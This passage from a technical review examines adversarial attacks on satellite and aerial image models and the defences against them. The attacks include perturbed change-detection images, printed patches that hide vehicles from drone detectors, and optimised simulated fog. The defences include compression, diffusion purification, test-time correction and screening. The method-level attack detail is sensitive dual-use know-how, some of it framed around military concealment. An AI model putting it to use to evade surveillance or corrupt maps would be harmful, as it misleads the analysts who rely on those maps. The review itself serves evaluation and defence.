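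These figures understate how much damage an attack on one image can do, because the semantic change F-score averages over both dates. Most readers of a change map want the full transition, such as "farmland to building", which is wrong if either label is wrong. *MaskSCD* (2026) uses a stricter score that counts a changed pixel as correct only if both labels are right. A model's score on this measure can't exceed its score for the worse of the two dates. When the attacker altered one image, the score for that image's date fell by 82% to 91%, nearly as much as when the attacker altered both.

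*MaskSCD* also counts predicted changes that contradict the model's own land-cover maps, such as a pixel marked as changed but labelled "forest" at both dates. A user could run this check on a suspicious map without knowing the true land cover. But an attacker who knew about the check could try to make the model assign a different wrong label at each date. The check would also raise false alarms on a dataset like SECOND, where replacing one building with another counts as a change.

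### Random noise and misaligned pixels

Yu and colleagues compared four attacks with two controls, random noise and small shifts of the images. The attacks were PGD, one-step FGSM, iterated FGSM, and a margin attack, which tries to push the correct label's score below that of the highest-scoring wrong label. The table gives the range of average losses across the six models when both images were altered.

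| Change to the images | Loss of semantic change F-score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| Shift of up to one pixel | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| FGSM | 47.4% to 59.8% |
| Margin attack | 67.5% to 76.1% |
| PGD | 85.2% to 89.7% |
| Iterated FGSM | 85.9% to 91.0% |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5/255, a quarter of the attack's budget, so it was a weaker control than a matched one, which would move every value by the full 2/255 in a random direction. Even if a matched control made the loss sixteen times larger, the loss would still be below 1%, far less than under any of the attacks.

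The misalignment control shifted each image independently by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, so the two images could be up to two pixels apart in either direction. The models' scores fell by 4% to 8% on LandsatSCD and by at most 2.2% on the other datasets. A Landsat pixel is 30 metres wide, so many fields and buildings span only a few pixels and a larger share of their area lies near an edge.

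These controls show that the models can tolerate tiny random disturbances, but larger ordinary errors can still do serious damage. *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) explains that even small shifts can cause false change along the edges of objects, especially if a model subtracts one date from the other. Its own model lost accuracy only gradually with shifts of 2 to 8 pixels, but its training pairs had the same shift. *DiffRegCD* (2025) found that several other detectors deteriorated sharply under large displacements, although that test used street scenes. In *Non-Registration Change Detection* (2025), random rotation did the most harm to detectors of changed buildings.

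Single-image benchmarks such as REOBench, by Li and colleagues, are of little use for measuring this weakness, because shifting an image misaligns it only relative to a second image.

The attacks in the table were probably not the strongest possible either. Iterated FGSM and PGD differ only in their starting point, yet iterated FGSM did slightly better on every model, which suggests that ten steps were too few for PGD to converge. Against FoBa, an attack on the change mask did more damage than the main attack on three of the four datasets. Choosing the better of these two objectives for each dataset would have raised FoBa's average loss from 85% to about 92%.

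### Repeating the test with a foundation-model encoder

Perturbations computed on one of the six models mostly failed on the others, lowering the semantic F-score by only 4.4% on average. BGSNet and CPGNet, which share an encoder design, were a partial exception. Perturbations computed on CPGNet lowered BGSNet's score by 26.6% on average and by 53.3% on the SECOND dataset. Change detectors built on the same foundation-model encoder could share its weights as well as its design, so the low average is weak evidence that they would resist perturbations computed on a different model.

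A new test could use existing change detectors built on general vision models. *SemDINO* (2026) cites several, including ChangeDINO and SCD-SAM. SCD-SAM adapts the Segment Anything Model, whose public encoder attackers have already used to damage maps of roads.

Shen and colleagues offer a better basis for comparison because they attached the same decoder to different encoders and trained each combination on SECOND. The semantic change F-score was 64.8 with an ordinary ResNet50. With encoders pretrained on overhead imagery, it was 65.0 for SatMAE, 64.9 for Scale-MAE and 66.4 for PerA. Because these scores on clean images are so close, a large gap under attack would be easier to attribute to the encoder and its pretraining. Shen and colleagues argue that pretraining on Earth imagery helps a model ignore changes in season and light, but they did not test whether it also helps against changes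 crafted by an attacker.

A repeat would need to run the white-box attack on all four encoders, with the attacker able to alter either one image or both. It would also need to test an attack computed on the public encoder alone against frozen, LoRA-adapted and fully fine-tuned versions. Because the decoder finds change by subtracting one date's features from the other's, a pattern from this second attack that shifted both sets of features in the same way might largely cancel out in the change mask and still corrupt the labels. The same pattern in only one image might produce false change across the whole scene.

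The test would need a modest amount of computing time. A training step with PerA, the largest of these encoders, took Shen and colleagues about half a second. If an attack step takes about as long, ten steps on each of SECOND's 1,694 test pairs would take roughly two and a half hours.

A test on SECOND would still miss most of what distinguishes a model like Prithvi. All four datasets in the August study have only three colour channels, including LandsatSCD, although the Landsat satellites record more. Testing Prithvi would require image pairs or longer series with all six bands, a perturbation budget for each band, and separate attacks on one date and on several.

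## Physical patterns against an aerial car detector

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patterns, placed them on or around real cars, and filmed the cars from above. They describe this as one of the first physical attacks on aerial imagery. Czaja and colleagues had only simulated their patches. Du and colleagues attacked a single-task detector of a now-old type, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

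The patterns were adversarial patches, which cover only a small part of the scene. Within that area, the attacker can use any colours a printer can reproduce and is not limited to changing pixels by a few brightness steps.

### What a physical test adds

In a digital test, software pastes the pattern into an image that goes directly to the model. In a physical test, the printer, weather, air and camera all change the pattern before it reaches the model.

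Printers cannot reproduce every colour. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured one printer and found that its colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. Outdoors, sunlight adds glare and shade darkens the pattern. The pattern also looks squashed from a camera angled away from vertical. In the paper's simulations, a roof decal made a segmentation model miss the vehicle in 28.9% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and in none when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

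Higher altitude reduces the number of pixels the pattern fills, unless the operator uses a longer lens or a finer sensor. Fog and rain lower the contrast, and dust or leaves can hide part of the design. The attacker has almost no control over these conditions.

### Averaging over simulated conditions

A pattern optimised for one image often fails on the next, as Czaja and colleagues found. The usual remedy is a method called expectation over transformation. At each step, the software pastes the current pattern into a training image, applies a random simulated change, and measures the model's response. Over many steps, it looks for the pattern P that works best on average:

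minimise over P: the average of score( t(x, P) ) over images x and simulated conditions t

For a car detector, the score is the model's confidence that it has found an object. Du and colleagues randomly changed the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and added noise. In some runs, they also added simulated sun, rain, snow, fog or autumn leaves to the whole image. Two penalties kept the colours printable and the pattern smooth.

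Averaging prepares a pattern only for the conditions included in the simulation, and makes it weaker in each condition than a pattern designed for that condition alone. Shrestha and colleagues measured this loss of strength on 24 simulated views. Printable patterns optimised separately for each view succeeded in all of them, but this is an upper bound because the researchers tested each pattern on the image they had used to design it. A single printable pattern designed for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded in 42% of the views.

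Du and colleagues found that patterns designed without simulated weather reduced the detector's confidence more than patterns designed with it, even when the test images contained simulated weather. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the comparison digitally and reached the same conclusion for patterns around the car. But in their results, patterns designed with weather did more to lower average precision, which measures whether the detector finds the cars. Average precision was 56.2% on clean images, 7.5% with patterns designed without weather and 4.9% with patterns designed with it. The value of simulated weather therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to lower the detector's confidence or its average precision.

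### The detector, the scenes and the measures

The detector was YOLOv3, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs. Du and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 small overhead images of cars from the Cars Overhead with Context dataset. It achieved an average precision of 50% on the test images. The attack was white-box.

One scene was a side street, filmed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up. The other was a car park, filmed from a drone at 60 metres. The attackers designed the patterns using their own photographs of the same two places from the same heights, an advantage a real attacker might lack.

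They tried two placements. In one, the pattern covered about a square metre of the car's roof. In the other, three strips lay on the ground around the car, so the attacker could drive it into position without putting anything on it. They tested the second placement only in the side street because the cars in the car park stood too close together.

YOLOv3 gives each possible object an objectness score between 0 and 1, and the detector reported a car if the score was at least 0.5. With s for the score without a pattern and s′ for the score with one, the two main measures were:

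digital reduction = average over cars of (s − s′) / s

physical ratio = (average s′ over frames with the pattern) / (average s over frames without it)

A physical ratio of 0.25 means the pattern cut the average score by three quarters. A third measure, the normalised detection rate, compares how often the detector found the car with and without the pattern. This rate is closer to what a user cares about, because a pattern can greatly reduce the score and still leave it above the detection threshold.

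### From the simulated pattern to the printed one

The table converts the physical ratios into percentage reductions. The digital figures are for unaltered test images and the patterns the team printed, which were designed without simulated weather. The random patterns had the same size and position but were not optimised.

| Scene and placement | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, physical |
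|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% (six settings) |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 57% and 25% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 79%, 49% and 25% |

On roofs in the side street, the printed patterns worked about as well as the simulated ones, with an average reduction of 73%. In the other two cases, the average reduction fell from 81% in simulation to 41% in print for patterns around the car, and from 88% to 51% for roofs in the car park. These comparisons are rough because the two measures average the scores differently, and because the simulated tests covered all the cars in a scene while the printed tests covered only two or three.

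Woo and Lee offer a plausible reason why the patterns around the car lost so much of their effect. A pattern on the roof stays in the same position on the car when it moves, but a pattern on the ground works by changing the car's surroundings, so a small parking error or a change in viewpoint can spoil the alignment.

The physical tests had no random-pattern control, so the car park results are hard to interpret. In the digital car park test, a random pattern lowered the scores by 51%, more than the printed patterns did on two of the three cars. Any busy design covering part of the roof might therefore have produced those two results. The side-street results are better evidence of a real attack, because even the smallest physical reduction there was more than twice the reduction from a random pattern in the digital test.

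The white car in the car park also shows why the detection rate matters. Without patterns, most cars in that scene scored above 0.9. A 25% reduction from 0.9 leaves about 0.67, still well above the threshold, so the detector probably still found this car in most frames. In a more successful example, a pattern around a car in the side street reduced the car's score from 0.914 to 0.288.

Du and colleagues report reductions of 25% to 85% across their physical tests, although the largest in their table is 80%. They filmed thousands of frames but only three cars, and frames of the same car are not independent trials. In the car park, each car appeared in only one kind of light, so differences between the cars' results could be due to the light or to the cars' colour or shape. The tests included sun and shade but no rain, snow or fog.

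Woo and Lee also include a table of physical results, but it cites Du and colleagues and contains the same eleven values, so it should not count as a second physical test. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite Woo and Lee's paper as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical attacks.

Other researchers soon tried different targets and placements. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) introduced patches meant to hide aircraft, and *CBA* (2023) put the pattern in the background so the attacker would not have to cover the target.

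### How many pixels a pattern fills

The number of pixels across a pattern is its width divided by the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table gives this number for a square pattern 2 metres wide. The last column shows how wide a pattern must be to span 20 pixels.

| Imagery | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels across the pattern | Pixels in the whole pattern | Width needed for 20 pixels |
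|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-flying drone | 10 cm | 20 | 400 | 2 m |
| Commercial satellite | 50 cm | 4 | 16 | 10 m |
| Sentinel-2, sharpest bands | 10 m | 0.2 | 0.04 | 200 m |
| Prithvi's training data | 30 m | 0.07 | 0.004 | 600 m |

Each pixel records roughly the average colour of the ground it covers, so any detail much smaller than a pixel disappears. Repeating stripes show up only if each light and dark pair spans at least about two pixels. A 2-metre pattern can therefore show about ten pairs at 10 centimetres per pixel, two at 50 centimetres and none at 10 metres.

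Twenty pixels may still be too few. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a 2-metre decal at different altitudes and tested it on SegFormer-B0, a small segmentation model to which the attacker had full access. Their published camera settings give the decal's approximate width in pixels at each altitude.

| Altitude | Pixels across the decal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 75 to 47 | 69.1% |
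| 30 to 40 m | 47 to 36 | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 36 to 28 | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 28 to 23 | 3.6% |

The attack had almost stopped working while the decal was still more than 20 pixels wide. Each row comes from only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, and the figures might differ for another model or a pattern designed for greater heights. But the drop is so steep that we can't assume a pattern works just because the camera can see it.

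In drone imagery, a pattern small enough to fit on a vehicle is a realistic threat at low altitude but a doubtful one higher up, unless the camera has a longer lens. In a commercial satellite image at 50 centimetres per pixel, the attacker controls the colours of about 16 pixels. A car is only about nine pixels long at this resolution, so 16 pixels could still affect a detector, but they leave very little room for a design. A building's roof or a large tarpaulin would offer more. None of the physical tests described here used satellite images.

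In Sentinel-2 imagery, a 2-metre pattern covers only 4% of one 10-metre pixel, so even changing it from perfect black to perfect white would alter that pixel by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is larger than the pixel budget of 2/255 used in many digital tests, but those attacks adjust every value in the image, while this one changes a single pixel. Sentinel-2 also can't resolve individual cars, so models use it for larger features such as fields and floods. A pattern 20 pixels wide would cover 4 hectares of ground, so an attacker would be changing the land cover that the model is supposed to map.

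This limit applies only to attackers on the ground, not to those with access to the image file.

### RAND's test in the desert

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) took the point of view of a military attacker in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They imagined an army that wants to hide a valuable asset from an enemy who uses AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted signals.

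The team first tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model, using a small classifier of everyday images that was 73% accurate. A digital attack lowered its accuracy to 8% when the team had full knowledge of the model, and to 18% when they had neither its design nor its training data. Keeping these secret therefore gave the model little protection, although it was far simpler than a geospatial foundation model.

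The attack was much less effective in the physical test. The researchers drove a Jeep around a desert property in California with printed patterns on the vehicle or beside its route, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The attack targeted detectors fine-tuned on satellite images, aerial photographs of cars, or drone images of a military vehicle. Digital versions had reduced detection almost to zero on all three. The printed patterns caused errors only at low altitude, such as detecting one Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the attack stopped working.

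The technical companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), goes further and calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". That is too strong, given the effects at low altitude. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluations were qualitative and that they did not systematically explore the possible settings. The detectors were also poorly suited to the desert, and the one trained on satellite images often mistook the Jeep for a building.

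Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues, whose patterns worked from 40 and 60 metres. Du's team designed its patterns with photographs of the streets and parking spaces where it tested them, taken from the same heights, whereas the RAND team used existing datasets and then filmed in unfamiliar terrain. The cameras and detectors also differed. Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker needs to know the place and the camera as well as the model.

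Zhang and colleagues conclude that these attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper ways of hiding things often work better. They estimate that at real surveillance distances, patterns might have to be at least as large as football fields, which would make them too large for vehicles. The last column of the earlier table is consistent with their conclusion.

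They also calculate that even an attack with a 99% success rate would let a video detector identify the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This argument is weaker because it treats every frame as a separate chance, when neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds, then be visible for a long stretch when the viewpoint changes.

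Their proposed defences include running separate models on the same scene at several scales and combining cameras with other sensors, such as radar, whose images are not affected by printed patterns. An attacker could instead place metal reflectors on vehicles, and in a simulation these lowered a radar detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its average precision back to 56%.

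### Recent tests and foundation models

In the most recent physical test described here, from September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast scale model vehicles. They photographed the models from proportionally shorter distances, so that the models filled as many pixels as real vehicles would from the air. This reproduces the resolution but not the haze, the camera's motion or the surface of a full-size car.

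The attack targeted RetinaNet, a conventional object detector. In 21 pairs of photographs at simulated heights of about 20 to 50 metres, the decal never hid the vehicle. The researchers calculate from this that the true success rate is unlikely to exceed 13.3%, so it could still be as high as the 12.1% they found in simulation. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the photographs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 35%. The decal succeeded once at closer range.

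The failure is unsurprising because the decal had little effect on detectors even in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with an ordinary printed design of the same size. The optimised decal made the four detectors fail in 3% to 7% of cases, but the ordinary design caused about a third to nine tenths as many failures, depending on the detector.

Patterns intended to confuse machine vision have also appeared in the field. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) reports that Russian military trucks now carry zebra stripes, which an AI model is unlikely to have seen in training. The note includes no measurement of the stripes' effect. It also contains no indication that anyone optimised them against a particular model, so they may be closer to traditional camouflage than to an adversarial patch.

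The detectors attacked in these physical tests (YOLOv3, RetinaNet and RAND's detectors) were all convolutional networks built for object detection, not foundation models. Other physical tests from 2025 and 2026 may exist, and some may have used larger models.

The nearest evidence comes from the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, which included CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes. Like GeoChat, it is built on CLIP. The attackers had optimised the decals on other models. With the prompt "a car", CLIPSeg failed on 43% of the vehicles that carried a printable decal and 33% of those that carried the ordinary design. The optimisation therefore added about 10 percentage points, far more than for any detector, but most of the failures again came from the mere presence of an object.

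CLIPSeg was also weak at this task before any attack. Even in clean images, the prompt "a vehicle seen from above" produced no vehicle outlines accurate enough to count as correct. A model trained on overhead images might resist such decals better, or an attacker might do more damage by computing the pattern directly on its public encoder. To test this on a model like GeoChat, researchers could film the same cars from several heights with an optimised pattern, a random pattern of the same size, and no pattern.

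## Adversarial fog and the filtering of input images

FogFool, an attack from April 2026, hides its perturbation in a layer of simulated fog. The attacker needs access to the image file, unlike someone who lays printed patterns on the ground. Its developers designed the fog partly to survive input filtering, which alters or rejects images before the model sees them. Filtering appeals to users of a geospatial foundation model because they can add it without retraining an encoder someone else published.

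### Fog shaped to mislead a classifier

The attack starts from a random pattern with the uneven look of real fog and blends it with the image:

altered image = b · fog + (1 − b) · original image

It then adjusts the fog in small steps that increase the classifier's loss, blurring the pattern slightly after each step to keep it looking natural. In the main tests b was 0.6, so the scene kept only 40% of its contrast. This fog brightens a black pixel by at least 31 levels out of 255, about twice GeoThreat's whole budget.

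*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* used two collections of labelled aerial scenes, UCM and the larger NWPU, which has 45 classes. It left out NWPU's "cloud" class, which is easily confused with fog. The attack was tested on eight convolutional networks fine-tuned for scene classification, from the old AlexNet to EfficientNet-B0, none of which was a foundation model.

With full access to the networks it attacked, FogFool changed the label of 96.8% of the UCM images and almost all of the NWPU images that they had first classified correctly. PGD did slightly better on both datasets. Ordinary fog of the same density did far less harm, and most of the networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy. This comparison shows that the networks failed mainly because of the exact shape of FogFool's fog.

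The optimised part of the fog is also small. Under the published settings, the optimisation can change any pixel by less than 10 brightness steps from its value under unoptimised fog with the same blurring, which is close to the limit in ordinary pixel attacks. But because the fog has already reduced the scene's contrast to 40%, this change is equivalent to about 24 steps in a clear image.

In the black-box test, the attacker computed the fog on three of the networks and tried it on the other five. The table compares the results with those of TI-FGSM, the competing attack with the highest average, which also smooths its updates.

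| Victim | UCM, FogFool | UCM, TI-FGSM | NWPU, FogFool | NWPU, TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.2% | 19.4% | 74.6% | 48.4% |
| VGG16 | 41.8% | 40.6% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet101 | 56.8% | 61.8% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet201 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.6% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Average | 51.6% | 50.6% | 83.7% | 76.3% |

The developers emphasise the 83.7% average on NWPU, but much of FogFool's lead comes from AlexNet, a network from 2012. Without AlexNet, the lead on NWPU shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.8, and on UCM FogFool falls 5 points behind. Some of the successes may also be due to the fog itself rather than its optimisation, and the transfer results include no separate figures for unoptimised fog on each victim model that would allow a check.

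The developers attribute the transfer to FogFool shifting the features of different networks in similar ways. On NWPU, its shifts were more alike across networks than those of any other attack (0.45 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, against 0.38 for the next best). On UCM, it tied with one competing attack at 0.39, so the explanation fits the results better on NWPU, the larger dataset.

Some of the errors would look plausible to an analyst. For example, all the networks tended to misclassify foggy chaparral (dry scrubland) as forest. Other errors were specific to one network, such as ResNet50's tendency to classify foggy scenes as golf courses.

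All of this fog is simulated. Nobody can shape real fog to within a few brightness steps, so FogFool is an attack on the image file, although its developers call it physically plausible. The fog would also be harder to fake for a model like Prithvi, because thin haze fades at longer wavelengths. A scene with equally thick haze in the blue and shortwave infrared bands would look wrong to anyone who compared them. Many users of satellite data also discard cloudy or hazy scenes before analysis, which would remove some of FogFool's images even if those users didn't know about the attack. REOBench's tests with natural haze don't show how a foundation model would respond to adversarial fog, because their haze was random.

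### What compression and smoothing remove

Many pixel perturbations look like fine grain, with neighbouring pixels pushed in opposite directions. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels cancels much of this grain. Its effect on a wavy pattern depends on the pattern's period P, the distance from one bright stripe to the next. A Gaussian blur of width σ keeps this share of the pattern's strength:

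share kept = exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

| Distance between bright stripes | Share kept by a blur of one pixel |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.7% |
| 4 pixels | 29% |
| 8 pixels | 73% |
| 16 pixels | 93% |
| 64 pixels | 99.5% |

Blurring the input image leaves a bank of fog 64 pixels wide almost unchanged. A stronger blur would weaken the fog, but it would first erase the roads, roofs and field edges that the model relies on.

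JPEG compression similarly preserves broad patterns better than fine ones. It divides the image into blocks of 8 x 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of patterns from uniform to finely chequered, and rounds the fine ones most coarsely. With the standard brightness table at quality 50, the setting in the FogFool tests, a fine chequerboard that alternates between 7 brightness steps above and below the block's average disappears. JPEG rounds the average itself only to the nearest 2 steps, so a patch of fog that brightens a whole block by 10 steps remains.

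By this reasoning, fog should largely withstand JPEG compression, but the published results on UCM only partly support that. For ResNet50, compression reduced FogFool's success rate from 96.6% to 30.1%, undoing more than two thirds of its successes. PGD fell to 21.6% and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, to 28.1%. FogFool was the strongest of the three after compression, but by only 2 points over AutoAttack.

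A likely reason is that JPEG compression erases some of the small optimised adjustments that cause the errors. The last of these adjustments have had very little blurring, so some are probably fine enough to be erased. The broad fog survives compression, but most of the networks can cope with ordinary fog.

The second filter, total variation minimisation, discards half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image, making areas flat where possible. The gap between the attacks was much wider with this filter. For DenseNet121, FogFool kept a success rate of 68.3%, compared with 23.8% for PGD and 22.8% for AutoAttack.

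This could mean that the fog pattern survived smoothing, as the developers believe, or that the filter damaged the foggy images more than the clear ones. Fog leaves roads and roofs with 40% of their contrast, and a filter biased towards flat areas is more likely to wipe out faint detail. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to smooth images with unoptimised fog and count the errors. The published comparison doesn't include this control, or the accuracy on clean images after either filter.

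### Adding noise and taking it away again

Purification uses a generative model to make an image look clean again. This is usually a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023) built such a purifier for aerial images in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, three years before they tested the change-detection models described earlier.

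1. Before any attack, the defender trains a diffusion model on clean images of the kind the classifier will receive.
2. When an image x arrives, the purifier adds random noise ε to it. The noise level t sets how much of the image remains:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

3. The diffusion model removes the noise over t steps. It has learned only what clean images look like, so it should remove the perturbation too.
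4. The classifier receives the result.

The factor aₜ is close to 1 when t is small and falls as t grows. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the scene and forces the diffusion model to generate the missing detail. Yu and colleagues tried 12 noise levels, from 10 to 120 out of a possible 1,000. On the usual schedule, these correspond to noise of about 6 to 48 brightness steps. For each dataset and attack, they purified 100 attacked images at every level and looked for the level at which the classifier's features best resembled those of clean images.

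The attacked models were four convolutional classifiers pretrained on everyday photographs, and four segmentation networks. The seven attacks included FGSM, iterated FGSM and the CW margin attack, all computed with full access to the attacked model. Two others, Mixcut and Mixup, were black-box attacks that Xu and Ghamisi had developed earlier. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, which scored 96.4% on clean images from both UCM and AID.

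| Attack | UCM, undefended | UCM, purified | AID, undefended | AID, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.9% | 78.0% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.0% | 66.5% | 0.0% | 56.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| Jitter | 6.3% | 80.5% | 3.7% | 69.3% |
| TPGD | 35.8% | 75.5% | 34.5% | 62.2% |
| Mixcut (black-box) | 8.3% | 54.2% | 2.6% | 34.8% |
| Mixup (black-box) | 3.6% | 49.0% | 0.1% | 34.5% |

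The gains were large, but accuracy stayed at least 16 points below the clean score in every case. Purification worked worst against the two black-box attacks, even though they were designed without access to the victim model. Attacks made to transfer between networks may rely on broader patterns, which are harder to mask with noise.

Fog would probably be even harder to filter out. Noise of 22 brightness steps largely hides a perturbation of 10 steps at any single pixel, but the noise averages out over an area. Across a patch of 32 x 32 pixels, its average is typically about 0.7 steps, so a patch of fog 10 steps brighter than its surroundings remains obvious. If the training images included some haze, the diffusion model may also treat the fog as a normal part of the scene and fail to remove it. Yu and colleagues did not test a fog attack.

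It is unknown how much purification reduces accuracy on clean images, because Yu and colleagues published clean scores only for unpurified images. Some of their segmentation results suggest that the reduction can be small. On the Vaihingen aerial images, the PSPNet network labelled 83.6% of pixels correctly on clean images and 81.8% on images that had been attacked with FGSM and then purified. In scene classification, the purifier itself may well cause part of the 16-point gap.

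PSGAN, an older purifier trained on attacked images, beat the diffusion model in some cases. With ResNet-18 on AID, it did better against five of the seven attacks, by up to 14 points. On UCM, it did better against FGSM but much worse against Mixup, where accuracy reached only 25.9%. A filter trained on known attacks can thus be the better choice as long as attackers use only those attacks.

Some published figures need checking. The undefended scores for one classifier, RegNetX, are identical on UCM and AID. They include an accuracy of 0.02%, which would require about 5,000 test images, but UCM has only 2,100 images in total. The scores for one competing purifier are identical on two segmentation datasets, and on the second they exceed the network's clean accuracy. These look like copying errors, and they do not affect the ResNet-18 figures.

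Moving the purifier to a new dataset weakened it. When Yu and colleagues trained the diffusion model on UCM and used it on AID, accuracy was 3 to 21 points lower than with a model trained on AID, depending on the attack and classifier, even though both datasets contain colour images of similar scenes. A geospatial foundation model may receive images from any continent and season, and a purifier for Prithvi would also have to learn six bands and four dates. Yu and colleagues also report that their method is slow and that very bright pixels can lead to uneven results. A diffusion model could also erase a small, unusual object that an analyst was looking for by replacing it with whatever normally occupies that kind of place. Their accuracy figures would hardly reveal such errors.

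### Corrections at test time

A more recent type of defence answers the attack with a perturbation of its own. It needs no extra generative model and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, tested two versions on CLIP, the type of encoder in GeoChat. For every image x that arrives, the defence looks for a small change c that moves the features as far as possible from where they are:

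maximise ‖f(x + c) − f(x)‖ over c, subject to |cᵢ| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel value i

If the attacker has pushed the image into a small region where CLIP gives the wrong answer, a strong push away from that region may restore the right one. The defender doesn't need to know the correct label. The first version, TTC, uses PGD for this search. Jiang and colleagues' own version, DOC, adds random sideways steps so that the search covers more directions. It also adjusts the strength of the correction according to how much a little random noise turns the image's features, since attacked images tend to be less stable.

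One of the 16 datasets was EuroSAT, a collection of small satellite images in ten land-cover classes. Without training on EuroSAT, CLIP classified each image by choosing the class whose text description matched it best. The table shows CLIP's accuracy.

| Defence | Clean images | PGD, budget 1/255 | PGD, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| Hedge Defense (2021) | 39.1% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
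| TTC | 53.1% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| DOC | 53% | 20.2% | 14.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy, so at the larger budget the corrections raised accuracy from zero to slightly above chance, which is of little use for mapping. Averaged over all 16 datasets, most of them everyday photographs, DOC reached 31.0% and TTC 21.2% at this budget. On the satellite images the two scored nearly the same, and TTC was slightly ahead under the CW attack.

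The rise in clean accuracy also has a simpler explanation than successful correction. Something about the small EuroSAT images suits CLIP badly, and almost any disturbance seems to help. When Jiang and colleagues added only random noise to the images, clean accuracy rose to 53.2%, as high as with either defence. Random noise alone gave only 0.15% accuracy under attack, however, so the corrections did contribute to robustness.

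TTC's results fail one of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Its accuracy was lower under the weaker attack, with a budget of 1/255 (12.2%), than under the stronger one, with a budget of 4/255 (14.2%), even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. PGD therefore did not find the most harmful images for the defended system at 4/255, where the true robust accuracy is at most 12.2%. It probably missed them because it was run against CLIP alone, without the correction that TTC applies afterwards.

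These results apply only loosely to GeoChat. Jiang and colleagues used a smaller CLIP encoder than GeoChat's, and matching an image with ten class descriptions is simpler than writing an answer. A correction that pushes the features away from their current position might also disturb the patch-level detail that GeoChat needs to locate objects.

### Screening images instead of repairing them

A screener flags suspicious images for a person to inspect but does not alter them. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026), a benchmark published in *Remote Sensing* in June, compared 20 networks as screeners, including conventional networks, models pretrained on Earth imagery and vision-language models. It therefore tested foundation models as detectors, not as targets of attack.

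The task was to tell authentic satellite images from three kinds of manipulation: content made by a generative model, adversarial patches, and pixel perturbations. Generated content and patches were generally easier to recognise when the test images resembled the training images. Most mistakes were confusions between authentic images and those with subtle pixel perturbations. Performance also dropped on unfamiliar variants of a manipulation and on images from other sources.

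How useful a screener is depends heavily on how rare manipulation is. Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era*, describe malicious use of AI on satellite images as real but not yet widespread. If p is the share of manipulated images, D the share of those that the screener catches, and F the share of authentic images that it flags by mistake, then:

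share of alarms that are false = (1 − p) · F / [ (1 − p) · F + p · D ]

The example below assumes that 1 image in 1,000 is manipulated and that the screener wrongly flags 2% of authentic images. The detection rates are also assumptions, chosen to follow the order of difficulty that Zaveri and Maiya found. Each row describes 100,000 images, including 100 manipulated images of the same type.

| Type of manipulation | Assumed detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
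|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 95% | 95 | 1,998 | 95.5% |
| Adversarial patch | 90% | 90 | 1,998 | 95.7% |
| Pixel perturbation | 60% | 60 | 1,998 | 97.1% |

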